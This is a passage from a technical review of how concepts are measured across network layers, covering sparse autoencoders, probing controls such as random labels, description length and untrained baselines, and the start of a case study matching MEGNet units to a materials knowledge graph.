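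Simon and Zou used the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers with 320 activations per amino acid, and trained autoencoders with 10,240 features for each layer. MacMillan and Ouellette trained their autoencoders on layer 8 of GraphCast's 16. In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) studied SMI-TED, which reads molecules written as text. They looked for chemical groups in a layer that represents the whole molecule as one vector.

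| Network | Concept | F1 of best single unit | F1 of best autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMI-TED | Nitrate group | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| SMI-TED | Acetylenic carbon | 0.079 | 0.933 |
| SMI-TED | Cyanamide | 0.030 | 0.667 |
| GraphCast | Tropical cyclone | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Autoencoders have an advantage in this comparison because their best match comes from 6,144 features, compared with 768 units for SMI-TED. But that advantage can hardly explain gaps this large.

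The higher scores don't mean that the autoencoder adds information. Cohen and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict whether a molecule is toxic to mitochondria. The classifiers scored 0.603 with the original units and 0.606 with the features, a difference well within the noise. The units already contained the information the classifier needed, but it was spread across 213 significant predictors, compared with 19 among the features. A concept that few units match in some layer may therefore be just as decodable there as in any other layer.

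### Features from a self-organizing map

A self-organizing map, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the 1980s, groups whole activation vectors instead of splitting them into parts. It's a grid of cells, each with a prototype vector $w_j$ as long as the activation vectors. For each training vector $x$, the procedure finds the cell $c$ with the closest prototype and then moves every prototype towards $x$:

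$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{d(j,c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)(x - w_j).$$

Here $d(j,c)$ is the distance between cells $j$ and $c$ on the grid, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ sets how far the update spreads. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, the winning prototype moves halfway to $x$, its direct neighbours move 30% of the way, and distant cells barely move. Both $\eta$ and $\sigma$ shrink during training. Neighbouring cells end up with similar prototypes, so the grid works as a map of the layer's activations.

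Each cell, or block of cells, is then a candidate feature, active for the inputs closest to it. An input belongs to exactly one cell, so a material that is both an oxide and very light needs a cell for that combination, whereas an autoencoder could activate one feature for each property. Short rules that combine several properties, such as those d'Aquin and Klochko fit with decision trees, are therefore a natural way to describe cells.

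The number of cells in the map affects the scores. Suppose a map has 100 cells with 1% of the inputs in each, and a concept applies to 30% of inputs. A cell that contains only examples of the concept has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/30, so its F1 is 0.06. On a map with four equal cells, such a cell would have an F1 of 0.91. Comparing layers by F1 therefore makes little sense unless their maps have the same number of cells.

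### Matches at different depths

In ESM-2, up to 2,548 autoencoder features per layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 single units. There were 32 times as many features as units, so the shares that matched were closer, at 25% of features and 14% of units. The number of different concepts is more informative. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the units only 15. Simon and Zou found a large gap between features and units in every layer.

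Several features can match the same concept. Simon and Zou describe three features that match the barrel-shaped part of one family of bacterial proteins, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. Only the first is specific to that family, while the other two also respond to similar barrels outside it. A layer can therefore gain matched features without representing more concepts.

Depth had a modest effect in Boltz-2, a network that predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules bound to them. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder at each of two depths and counted the concepts for which at least one feature reached an F1 of 0.5.

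| Layer | Recall counted per position | Recall counted per complex |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| 64 | 24.0% | 49.6% |

The earlier layer did better by 5.1 and 3.6 percentage points, while the choice of recall changed the result by about 25 points. With only two layers and one autoencoder each, this difference is only weak evidence that matches become rarer towards the output.

The best depth may also depend on the kind of concept. A study listed by the AI research institute Mila examined each layer's whole vectors in eight protein models, instead of single features. Basic chemical properties and short motifs were clearest in early layers, local folding patterns somewhat later, and domains in the middle.

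This order suggests that the choice of concepts can affect how scores vary with depth. Domains are the largest group of concepts that Simon and Zou's features matched. If the middle layers represent domains best, a total over all concepts will tend to peak there, even if early layers represent chemical properties just as well. A list with more chemical properties and fewer domains could move the peak towards the input. Plotting each kind of concept separately would be safer.

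Lists of known concepts also have gaps. Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20% of Simon and Zou's features across layers, and some apparent errors come from the database. For example, one feature that marks a conserved position in a motif called the Nudix box was strongly active on a protein. Swiss-Prot doesn't list the motif for that protein, but another database, InterPro, does, so a correct activation counted as an error in the F1 score.

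#### How good the autoencoder is at each layer

A concept may fail to match any feature because the autoencoder missed it. One check is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. Simon and Zou compare this loss with the loss from replacing the activations with zeros. By this measure, the autoencoders preserved between 98.4% (layer 4) and 100% (layer 6) of performance, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain large differences between layers. But zeros are an easy baseline to beat, and the autoencoder could miss a rare concept with almost no effect on the average.

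Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched the Swiss-Prot concepts. Their profile therefore compares the best result found at each layer, and training only one autoencoder per layer could produce a different profile.

Raw reconstruction errors are hard to compare between layers because activation vectors in transformers usually get longer with depth. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the squared error by the variance of the activations. Its autoencoders missed about 10% of the variance in the Pythia models but 30% in Llama 3.2 3B. Any concept in the missing part has no feature, so it would score 0 even if a probe on the original activations could detect it.

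### Testing a written explanation

A language model can write the labels, so a fixed list isn't necessary. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI developed this approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They showed GPT-4 text with a neuron's activation on every token and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A simulator, also a language model, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on new text. The score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 meant a perfect prediction and 0 meant the explanation didn't help.

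OpenAI applied this to all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2-XL. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more, and scores tended to be lower in later layers. This nearly reverses Network Dissection's result, where recognisable objects became more common with depth. The difference may arise partly because the explanations describe the text each neuron responds to. Many early neurons respond to particular words, which are easy to see in the text. A late neuron may instead help to choose the next word, which a description of the preceding text would capture poorly.

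The form of the test also matters. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that a test which asks only whether a feature is active can be nearly meaningless for rare features. If a feature is active on 0.01% of tokens, a random sample may contain no examples, and a judge that always answers no will make any explanation look perfect. If activations are instead sorted into ten equal-width bins up to the maximum, one extreme value can push nearly all the others into the lowest bin, so that they look the same.

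Zhang and Wang instead show the judge three texts with low, medium and high activation and ask it to rank them. Random guessing gets the order right one time in six. To check the method, they wrote correct explanations for 80 artificial features, along with false ones that swapped medium and high activation. The correct explanation scored higher than the false one for all 80 features with ranking, for 67 with the binned test and for at most 22 with the yes-or-no tests.

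They then tested over 600 autoencoders. The quarter of features that account for most of the activity had a ranking accuracy of 61.8%, against 64.1% for the rest. The more active features were also more likely to have near-duplicates, which are features with almost the same direction. The difference in accuracy is small, but it affects how to average over a layer. If every feature counts equally, thousands of rarely active features with slightly higher accuracy can outweigh the few that account for most of the activity.

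A feature can also be easy to describe in words without matching a fixed label well. Simon and Zou had Claude describe 1,200 ESM-2 features and predict their highest activation on new proteins. The median correlation between the predicted and real values was 0.72. But how well a feature could be described had a correlation of only 0.11 with how well it matched a Swiss-Prot concept. A layer's rank could therefore change with the choice of score.

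### New features and inherited ones

To test whether a concept emerges at the layer where it first matches a feature, a researcher has to check whether an earlier layer already had the same feature. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They ran 10 million tokens through separate autoencoders for each layer and compared every feature with every feature in the next layer. They counted a feature as passed on if its activations had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of a feature in the next layer.

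One feature for "panic" persisted from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer, before any attention. Someone who looked only at layer 5 could easily think layer 5 had produced the concept, when it came straight from the word's embedding.

Other features appear to combine earlier ones. A layer-2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer-1 features were also active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for Estonian and other names. Some features became more specialised. For example, a feature for "evidence" in general led to one for evidence in court.

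More than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and in later layers the share reached 80%. These figures depend on the threshold of 0.95, which Balcells and colleagues set by judging whether the descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. A lower threshold would count many of the new features as inherited. The researchers also checked whether features that disappeared were still present in the part of the next layer's activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and found no sign that they were. They suggest that these features may have split or merged with others.

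#### One autoencoder for all layers

Training a separate autoencoder for each layer takes a lot of compute, and according to *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), these autoencoders often learn redundant features. Lawson and colleagues trained a single autoencoder on the activations from every layer of a model, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. Each feature then has the same direction in every layer, so researchers don't have to match features between layers.

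For any one token, a feature was often active at only a single layer, and that layer varied from token to token. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream carries information forward. Activity at several layers for the same token accounted for only about 1 to 10% of the variation in a feature's layer, and differences between tokens accounted for the rest. A feature may therefore have no single layer where it appears, even within one model.

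The panic feature that survived six layers doesn't necessarily conflict with this result, because it was really six features from six autoencoders, linked because they were active on the same tokens. Their directions could change from layer to layer, whereas a shared feature has a fixed direction. If the network gradually rotates the direction it uses for a concept, the shared autoencoder may represent that concept with different features at different layers. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for such changes by first converting each layer's vectors into a form closer to the last layer's, but the overall pattern remained. Another possible cause is the TopK rule, which allowed only 32 active features per vector. A feature could become inactive because others had grown stronger, even though the vector still contained its information.

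#### What a layer adds to an earlier feature

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied a single step, from layer 7 to layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They searched for cases where a feature present after layer 7 and a feature of the layer-8 MLP's output together predicted a feature after layer 8. They then removed the MLP feature's contribution and measured the change in the predicted feature.

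In 38,125 of the 262,735 groups, the third feature changed by at least two standard deviations. In 88% of these cases, its direction resembled neither the earlier feature's nor the MLP feature's (cosine similarity below 0.7 for both). Tracing features only by direction would therefore have missed most of these strong links. In a partial check on the larger Gemma-3-4B, the same share was 53.6%, so the result may depend considerably on the model or the autoencoders.

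The MLP features often depended on earlier features. In a smaller experiment, Droste and colleagues removed the earlier feature in each of 4,096 pairs and measured the effect on the MLP feature. The MLP feature changed by at least two standard deviations in 91.9% of the pairs, although these were the highest-ranked pairs and not a typical sample. A feature can therefore be new at layer 8, with no close counterpart at layer 7, and still depend on an earlier feature.

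## Control experiments on probe and matching scores

The shape of a depth profile depends on both the network and the probe, readout or autoencoder that produced the scores. To separate these influences, researchers repeat the measurement after removing something that ought to matter, such as the meaning of the labels or the network's training. If the score barely changes, it was weak evidence about what the network had learned. These controls can change the scores of the first and last layers by very different amounts, and the best layer sometimes depends on which control is used.

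### Random labels

A probe with many weights can do well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this in ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT, which has an embedding layer and two further layers that take in the rest of the sentence. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for every distinct word and used it wherever that word occurred. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence and "quickly" a preposition. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

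$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units got 97.3% of the real labels right and 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting the nonlinear probe to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real labels by 0.1 points.

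The linear probe's results also change the order of the layers. The control accuracies for the untrained layer and layer 2 follow by subtraction.

| Layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer on top of ELMo's embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 (the last) | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 scores 0.6 points higher than the last layer in accuracy but 5.4 points lower in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify near the embeddings, and knowing the word is a strong clue to its part of speech. A probe on an early layer may therefore rely on recognising words. If so, the small fall in accuracy at the last layer could reflect a loss of word identity, with no loss of grammatical information.

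This doesn't hold for every concept. Hewitt and Liang also probed for the word that each word depends on grammatically. With the simplest probe, accuracy fell from 89.7% at layer 1 to 84.5% at layer 2. Selectivity also fell slightly, from 6.7 to 6.2, so layer 2 still scored lower after the control was applied. They describe layer 2 as more selective for all probes, but their figures contradict that in this case.

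*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind selectivity, that a network can hold no information about random labels. The paper tested a probe that other checks had rated as highly selective, and it still got 74.48% of random part-of-speech labels right. Each random label depends only on the word, and the layers of a language model do represent which word they are processing. Subtracting the control score therefore penalises early layers for containing real information. Selectivity is useful for detecting reliance on word identity, but it isn't a cleaner measure of how well a layer represents the concept.

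#### Choosing the right random labels

A control task has to let the probe use the same shortcut as the real task. For parts of speech the shortcut is the word, but it may differ for other concepts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which vectors from a model's written reasoning would help the model reach the right answer when inserted into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gave all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. The probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B (on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1), so they were detecting more than position.

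Shuffling labels across all examples is a much weaker control. In *What are They Thinking?*, probes trained on shuffled labels were about 50% accurate at every layer. This is expected whatever the layers contain, because shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to the test set. The result rules out some errors in the experiment, such as a leak between training and test data, but it can't show whether the probe relied on particular words.

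Shuffling does provide a baseline for numerical concepts. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) trained probes on shuffled targets ten times, averaged their errors and calculated

$$\text{probe error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on real targets}}{\text{error on shuffled targets}}.$$

If a probe predicted band gaps with an average error of 0.4 electronvolts and the shuffled version had an error of 1.0, the reduction would be 0.6.

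### Description length

Two layers can give the same final accuracy even if a probe needs far more data to reach it on one of them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that includes this effort. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a layer's activations, but only Alice has the labels. Alice sends the labels in blocks. After each block, both of them train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. With $K$ possible labels, $S$ blocks and $n_1$ examples in the first block, the total is

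$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)},$$

where $y_j$ is the label of example $j$, $h_j$ is its activation vector and $p_{b-1}$ is the prediction of the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$. A shorter code is better.

An invented example has 1,000 yes-or-no labels in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits for any layer. On layer A, the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.90 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, for a total of 100 + 61 + 37 = 198 bits. On layer B, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.95, so the total is 100 + 295 + 37 = 432 bits. A conventional test after training would give both layers the same score.

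Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a larger nonlinear probe and Hewitt and Liang's two kinds of label.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real labels | Accuracy: random labels | Code for real labels (kilobits) | Code for random labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones. Each word has the same random label wherever it appears, but its real label can depend on context. For example, "run" can be a noun or a verb, and its embedding doesn't show which. The random labels were still much harder to learn, so the code needed to describe them was much longer.

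Code length also separates layers 1 and 2 more clearly than accuracy does. Layer 1 had the higher accuracy with one random starting point for the probe (97.48% to 97.31%), and layer 2 did with another (97.48% to 97.38%). The code for layer 2 was consistently longer, by about 20% in the table.

Layer 1 is better for parts of speech by code length, the opposite of the ranking by selectivity. Code length measures how easily a probe learns the real labels, and word identity makes them easier to learn. Selectivity subtracts that advantage. Code length is probably more useful for building a part-of-speech tagger, while selectivity also helps in judging whether the layer represents grammar apart from vocabulary.

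### Untrained networks

An untrained layer can help a probe just by mixing information from neighbouring words. Voita and Titov tested this by keeping ELMo's trained embeddings, replacing all the weights above them with random ones, and then training probes for seven linguistic tasks.

| Task | Embeddings | Untrained layer 1 | Trained layer 1 | Trained layer 2 | Share of the first rise that the untrained layer reproduces |
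|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 68% |
| Phrase types | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 16% |
| Grammatical dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 72% |
| Named entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 44% |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 90.2 | 31% |
| References to the same thing | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 92.2 | 27% |
| Relations between two nouns | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 77.0 | 69% |

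The last column divides the untrained layer's gain over the embeddings by the trained layer's gain. For parts of speech, dependencies and noun relations, a layer with random weights produces about two thirds or more of the gain. A low score at the embedding layer followed by a jump is therefore poor evidence that the first layers have learned the concept. For phrase types, most of the gain comes from training.

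The late fall, however, must come from what ELMo learned, because random weights can't explain it. In the trained model, accuracy dropped from layer 1 to layer 2 on five of the seven tasks, by up to 1.7 points, but it never changed by more than 0.3 points between the untrained layers. Voita and Titov attribute the fall to the training objective. ELMo has only two layers above the embeddings, so these results can't show where such a fall would begin in a deeper network.

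#### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Feature matching needs the same control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- the model before any training
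- a copy with all weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- a similar copy that kept the trained input embeddings and output weights
- a noise baseline, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for each token, even when a word was repeated

Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, with 32 active at a time. The researchers sampled 100 features per autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each from examples. The same model was then given texts with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens activated the feature.

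The trained and untrained models scored similarly, while the noise baseline scored much lower. A layer can therefore have many features with accurate explanations without having learned any concepts. In untrained models, one feature in layer 12 was active on the word "trainers", and another in layer 4 on "papers". Every occurrence of a word starts from the same embedding, and random layers leave enough of it intact for an autoencoder to find. Features that respond to a single word are also very easy to explain.

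Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the models. For each feature, they calculated what share $q_t$ of its activity fell on each distinct token $t$, and then the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

The entropy of the tokens a feature responds to, measured in bits, is 0 for a feature that responds to only one token and 2 for one that responds equally to four. It rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the untrained ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their explanations well. One such feature, in layer 8 of the largest model, responded to phrases about economic development.

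In the three smallest models, the explanation scores generally fell with depth, whether the weights were random or trained. In Pythia-1B, they did not fall overall. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained version's scores fell in the later layers. Something other than learning could therefore at least partly explain OpenAI's finding that explanations of GPT-2-XL neurons get worse with depth. Testing an untrained copy of GPT-2-XL would help settle this.

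Heap and colleagues say that their result concerns the scores and doesn't show that autoencoders miss what trained models have learned. According to a reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the procedure for scoring explanations. Explanation scores can also conflict with other measures of the same autoencoders. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that larger autoencoders generally got higher explanation scores, but most designs became worse at keeping concepts separate as their size increased.

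#### Random parts in the autoencoder

Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of an autoencoder's weights at random values, or let its feature directions move only slightly from random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for explanations and 0.69 on sparse probing, which predicts a labelled concept from a few features. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72.

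Although their directions could move only "slightly", the restricted autoencoders had considerable room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. At that limit, it could still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its starting point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries, typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

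Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When the features varied realistically in frequency, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of them, mainly the most frequent ones, while accounting for 71% of the variance. If a concept is common in one layer's activations and rare in another's, its match could disappear in the second layer for this reason alone.

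Explanation scores also depend on how researchers produce them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text collection, the sample of examples, the model that writes the explanations, and the exact wording of the explanations. These choices accounted for most of the variation in scores, so they need to be the same for every layer.

### Word identity in the first layer

A probe on the average of the input embeddings can detect roughly which words a text contains, but not their order. In *What are They Thinking?*, such a probe reached 87% accuracy on the concept of ambition in Llama-3-8B. GPT-4o wrote the 11,854 texts in pairs modelled on the sentence structure of passages from books, with ambition present in one text and absent from the other. One ambitious example begins "I aim to reach a million followers this year", and its counterpart begins "I need the followers to see this".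 Words such as "aim", "reach" and "million" make the label easy to guess. A probe on the embedding of the last token, which is often just a full stop, has no access to these words, and its accuracy was close to 50%.

The first layer's score for the same model, texts and concept can therefore be close to chance or close to 90%, depending on the readout. This is also consistent with the early peaks of averaged vectors in the 25-model survey. Neither score shows that the embedding layer represents ambition as a concept.

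The researchers argue that longer texts show the limits of word counting. They had a language model write 50 stories of 32 sentences, each with ambition in only two sentences. At layer 13, a probe on the latest token's vector gave higher outputs in those two sentences than elsewhere. A probe on the running average of all token vectors so far did not show this pattern. But the averaged vectors also came from layer 13, where attention had already added much of the context. Averaging dilutes the signal from two sentences at any layer, so the experiment shows a weakness of the readout more than of word counting. A better test would use texts with the same words in both classes, so that only word order or context changes the label.

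### Scale, width and regularisation

Most probes include a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, to prevent overfitting. With ridge regression, a common choice for numerical concepts, the probe minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot h_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

If one layer's activations are ten times smaller than another's, the probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions, and the penalty on them is a hundred times larger. Using the same $\lambda$ for every layer therefore puts layers with small activations at a disadvantage.

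Suppose a single activation determines the concept exactly, $n$ is 1,000 and $\lambda$ is 100. Ridge regression shrinks the predictions by the factor $ns^2/(ns^2+\lambda)$, where $s$ is the activation's standard deviation.

| Standard deviation $s$ | Shrinkage factor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Both layers contain the same information, but their scores differ by 0.82. Transformer vectors usually grow with depth, so this error would tend to lower the early layers' scores and could by itself make scores rise with depth.

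Rescaling every unit to a standard deviation of 1 solves the problem in this example, but fails if a few activations are extremely large. Suppose a unit is at +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, except that one vector in a hundred has a value of 1,000. The standard deviation is then about 100, so rescaling reduces the useful difference from 2 to 0.02, and the penalty again suppresses it. If the previous layer has no such outliers, the score drops between the two layers even though the useful signal is unchanged. Subtracting the median and dividing by the interquartile range would avoid this.

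Researchers can check for lopsided activations with the condition number, which compares how far a layer's vectors spread in their widest and narrowest directions. Batra and colleagues explain that a high value can make a probe sensitive to noise, because using a narrow direction takes large weights. But the layer with the lowest condition number in each encoder scored 0.90 points worse on average than the last layer. So although lopsided activations can distort a profile, they don't seem to be the main reason for low scores in those encoders.

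#### Changing the number of inputs

The number of inputs to the probe can change the size of an early dip or reverse it. *What are They Thinking?* reduces each layer's last-token vectors to a few principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. The table gives the accuracy for ambition in Llama-3-8B.

| Inputs to the probe | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 74% | 73% |
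| 40 | 75% | 78% | 84% |
| 80 | 82% | 80% | 88% |
| 4,096 (all activations) | 81% | 91% | 92% |

Layer 1 scores 10 points below layer 15 with all 4,096 activations, but 2 points above it with only the first 80 components. One likely reason is that layer 15 carries part of the information in directions with little variation, which those components leave out.

Giving a probe more inputs can also lower its score. At layer 1 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy was 74% with 80 components but 69% with all 896 activations. Each component is a weighted sum of the activations, so a linear probe on all 896 could have made the same predictions as the smaller probe. The 5-point loss must therefore come from how the probe was fitted, for example overfitting, rather than from missing information.

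The effect of layer width can also be mistaken for an effect of depth in image networks. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a linear decoder could reconstruct each layer's input from its output in nine image classifiers. In seven of them, the $R^2$ for layers that combine neighbouring positions fell from about 1.0 at the first such layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. But how much a layer had to compress its input predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. They measured compression as the number of directions containing 98% of the input's variance, divided by the number of output channels. The decoder could recover nearly all of the input to layers that expand the number of channels, at any depth. In ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, where wide and narrow layers alternate, depth had no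 significant correlation with recoverability.

This experiment measured how well a layer's input could be recovered, not a human concept, but it shows why a drop at a narrow layer needs a comparison with a random layer of the same shape. Spiridonov and colleagues made that comparison and found that training made the input easier to recover in some architectures and harder in others.

### Choosing the peak after seeing the scores

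Luck can raise the best layer's score. Suppose a network has twelve layers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 400 examples. Chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the twelve would score about 83.3% on average, and both ends of the profile would appear to dip by about 3 points. In practice the layers are tested on the same examples, so their errors are partly correlated and the effect is smaller.

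The solution is to choose the layer on one set of examples and measure it on another. The comparison with the last layer is then fair even if the chosen layer did well on the first set by luck. Another option is to choose the layer without labels, as Batra and colleagues did with a formula based on the geometry of the activations. Their chosen layers beat the last layer by 1.2 points on average, compared with 3.0 points for layers chosen by test score. Label noise can't directly produce the 1.2-point gain, so a good part of the advantage of earlier layers in their encoders is probably real.

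### Controls to run before trusting a dip

For a dip at either end of a depth profile to count as evidence about the network, the study should include:

- the same profile for an untrained copy of the network, ideally both with and without the trained embeddings
- control labels that offer the most likely shortcut, such as word identity or position, scored at every layer
- at least two readouts, with the averaged input embeddings as a baseline
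- probes with the same number of inputs at every layer, activations rescaled in a way that tolerates outliers, and a penalty tuned separately for each layer
- for matched features, autoencoders of equal size and similar reconstruction quality, the same scoring procedure throughout, and a chance level that allows for the number of rules tried
- separate data for choosing the peak and measuring it, with several random starting points for the probe or autoencoder

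## A case study: a materials graph network matched to a knowledge graph

*Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning* (d'Aquin and Klochko, November 2025) reported lower scores at both ends of MEGNet, a graph neural network that updates vectors for bonds, atoms and the whole material. D'Aquin and Klochko described individual features with short rules about known properties of materials and compared seven layers. The scores depend heavily on layer width and on how easily a rule can fit 40 materials by chance, so the evidence for a dip is weaker than it first looks.

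### How MEGNet predicts a formation energy

The study's copy of MEGNet predicts formation energy, the change in energy when a material forms from its elements in their reference states. D'Aquin and Klochko took the trained network and a dataset of almost 70,000 materials from MatGL, a software library. The structures and energies come from the Materials Project, a public database of computed properties.

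For each crystal, MEGNet receives only the atomic numbers and the distances between nearby atoms. In the original model by Chen and colleagues, "nearby" means within 4 ångströms (0.4 nanometres). An embedding table supplies 16 numbers for each element, and a set of bell-shaped functions turns each distance into 100 numbers. The state vector, which represents the whole material, starts as two zeros for every crystal.

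Three blocks then update the bonds, the atoms and the state vector in turn:

$$e_k' = \phi_e(v_r, v_s, e_k, u), \qquad v_i' = \phi_v(\bar e_i', v_i, u), \qquad u' = \phi_u(\bar e', \bar v', u).$$

Here $e_k$ is the vector of bond $k$, $v_r$ and $v_s$ are the vectors of the two atoms it joins, and $u$ is the state vector. The vector $\bar e_i'$ is the average over the bonds of atom $i$, while $\bar e'$ and $\bar v'$ are averages over all the bonds and atoms in the crystal. Each $\phi$ is a small network with three steps. The block then adds its results to its input vectors.

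After MEGNet's first block, the state vector contains an average over the whole crystal, and the second block passes this average to every atom. An atom's representation can therefore reflect distant parts of the crystal after two blocks, even though each bond is short.

After the third block, a readout called set2set turns the atom vectors into one vector and the bond vectors into another. MEGNet joins both to the state vector and passes the result through three output steps. The last step has a single unit, whose activation is the predicted energy.

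According to Materials Virtual Lab's *Source code for megnet.models.megnet*, the three steps of each update function $\phi$ in the original program have 64, 64 and 32 units, and the output steps have 32, 16 and 1. Two further steps with 64 and 32 units prepare the bond, atom and state vectors before each update. *Benchmarking Materials Property Prediction Methods* (2020) lists the same widths for the preparatory steps, and *Accelerating Materials Discovery with Bayesian Optimization and Graph Deep Learning* (2021) gives the same widths for the update functions. MatGL contains a later version of the program, but d'Aquin and Klochko report that their smallest activation vector has 16 entries, which fits the second output step.

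MEGNet is no longer among the most accurate models of its kind. In *Materials Graph Library (MatGL), an open-source graph deep learning library*, Ko, Deng and colleagues measured its average error for formation energy at 0.037 electronvolts per atom. The library's other models had errors about 40% lower. They attribute the gap to MEGNet's description of geometry, which uses only bond lengths. A concept that depends on bond angles could therefore be hard to find in any of its layers.

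### Explaining a unit with a decision tree

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things. In the one d'Aquin and Klochko used, a material links to its properties, such as magnetisation, and to the elements it contains. Each element links to properties such as electron affinity, the energy change when a single atom gains an electron. The researchers used this graph to test whether a unit's activity follows any known property.

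1. Run all the materials through MEGNet and record the unit's activation. If the layer has a vector for every atom or bond, take the average.
2. Pick the 20 materials with the highest activations and the 20 with the lowest.
3. Collect every property up to two links away from each material. Average the values where there are several, so that a material made of lithium and oxygen gets the mean of the two elements' electron affinities.
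4. Drop any property that is missing for more than half of the materials, and replace the remaining gaps with 0.
5. Fit a decision tree that separates the two groups of 20, with a limit on the number of questions it can ask in a row.
6. Use the tree's accuracy as the unit's score.

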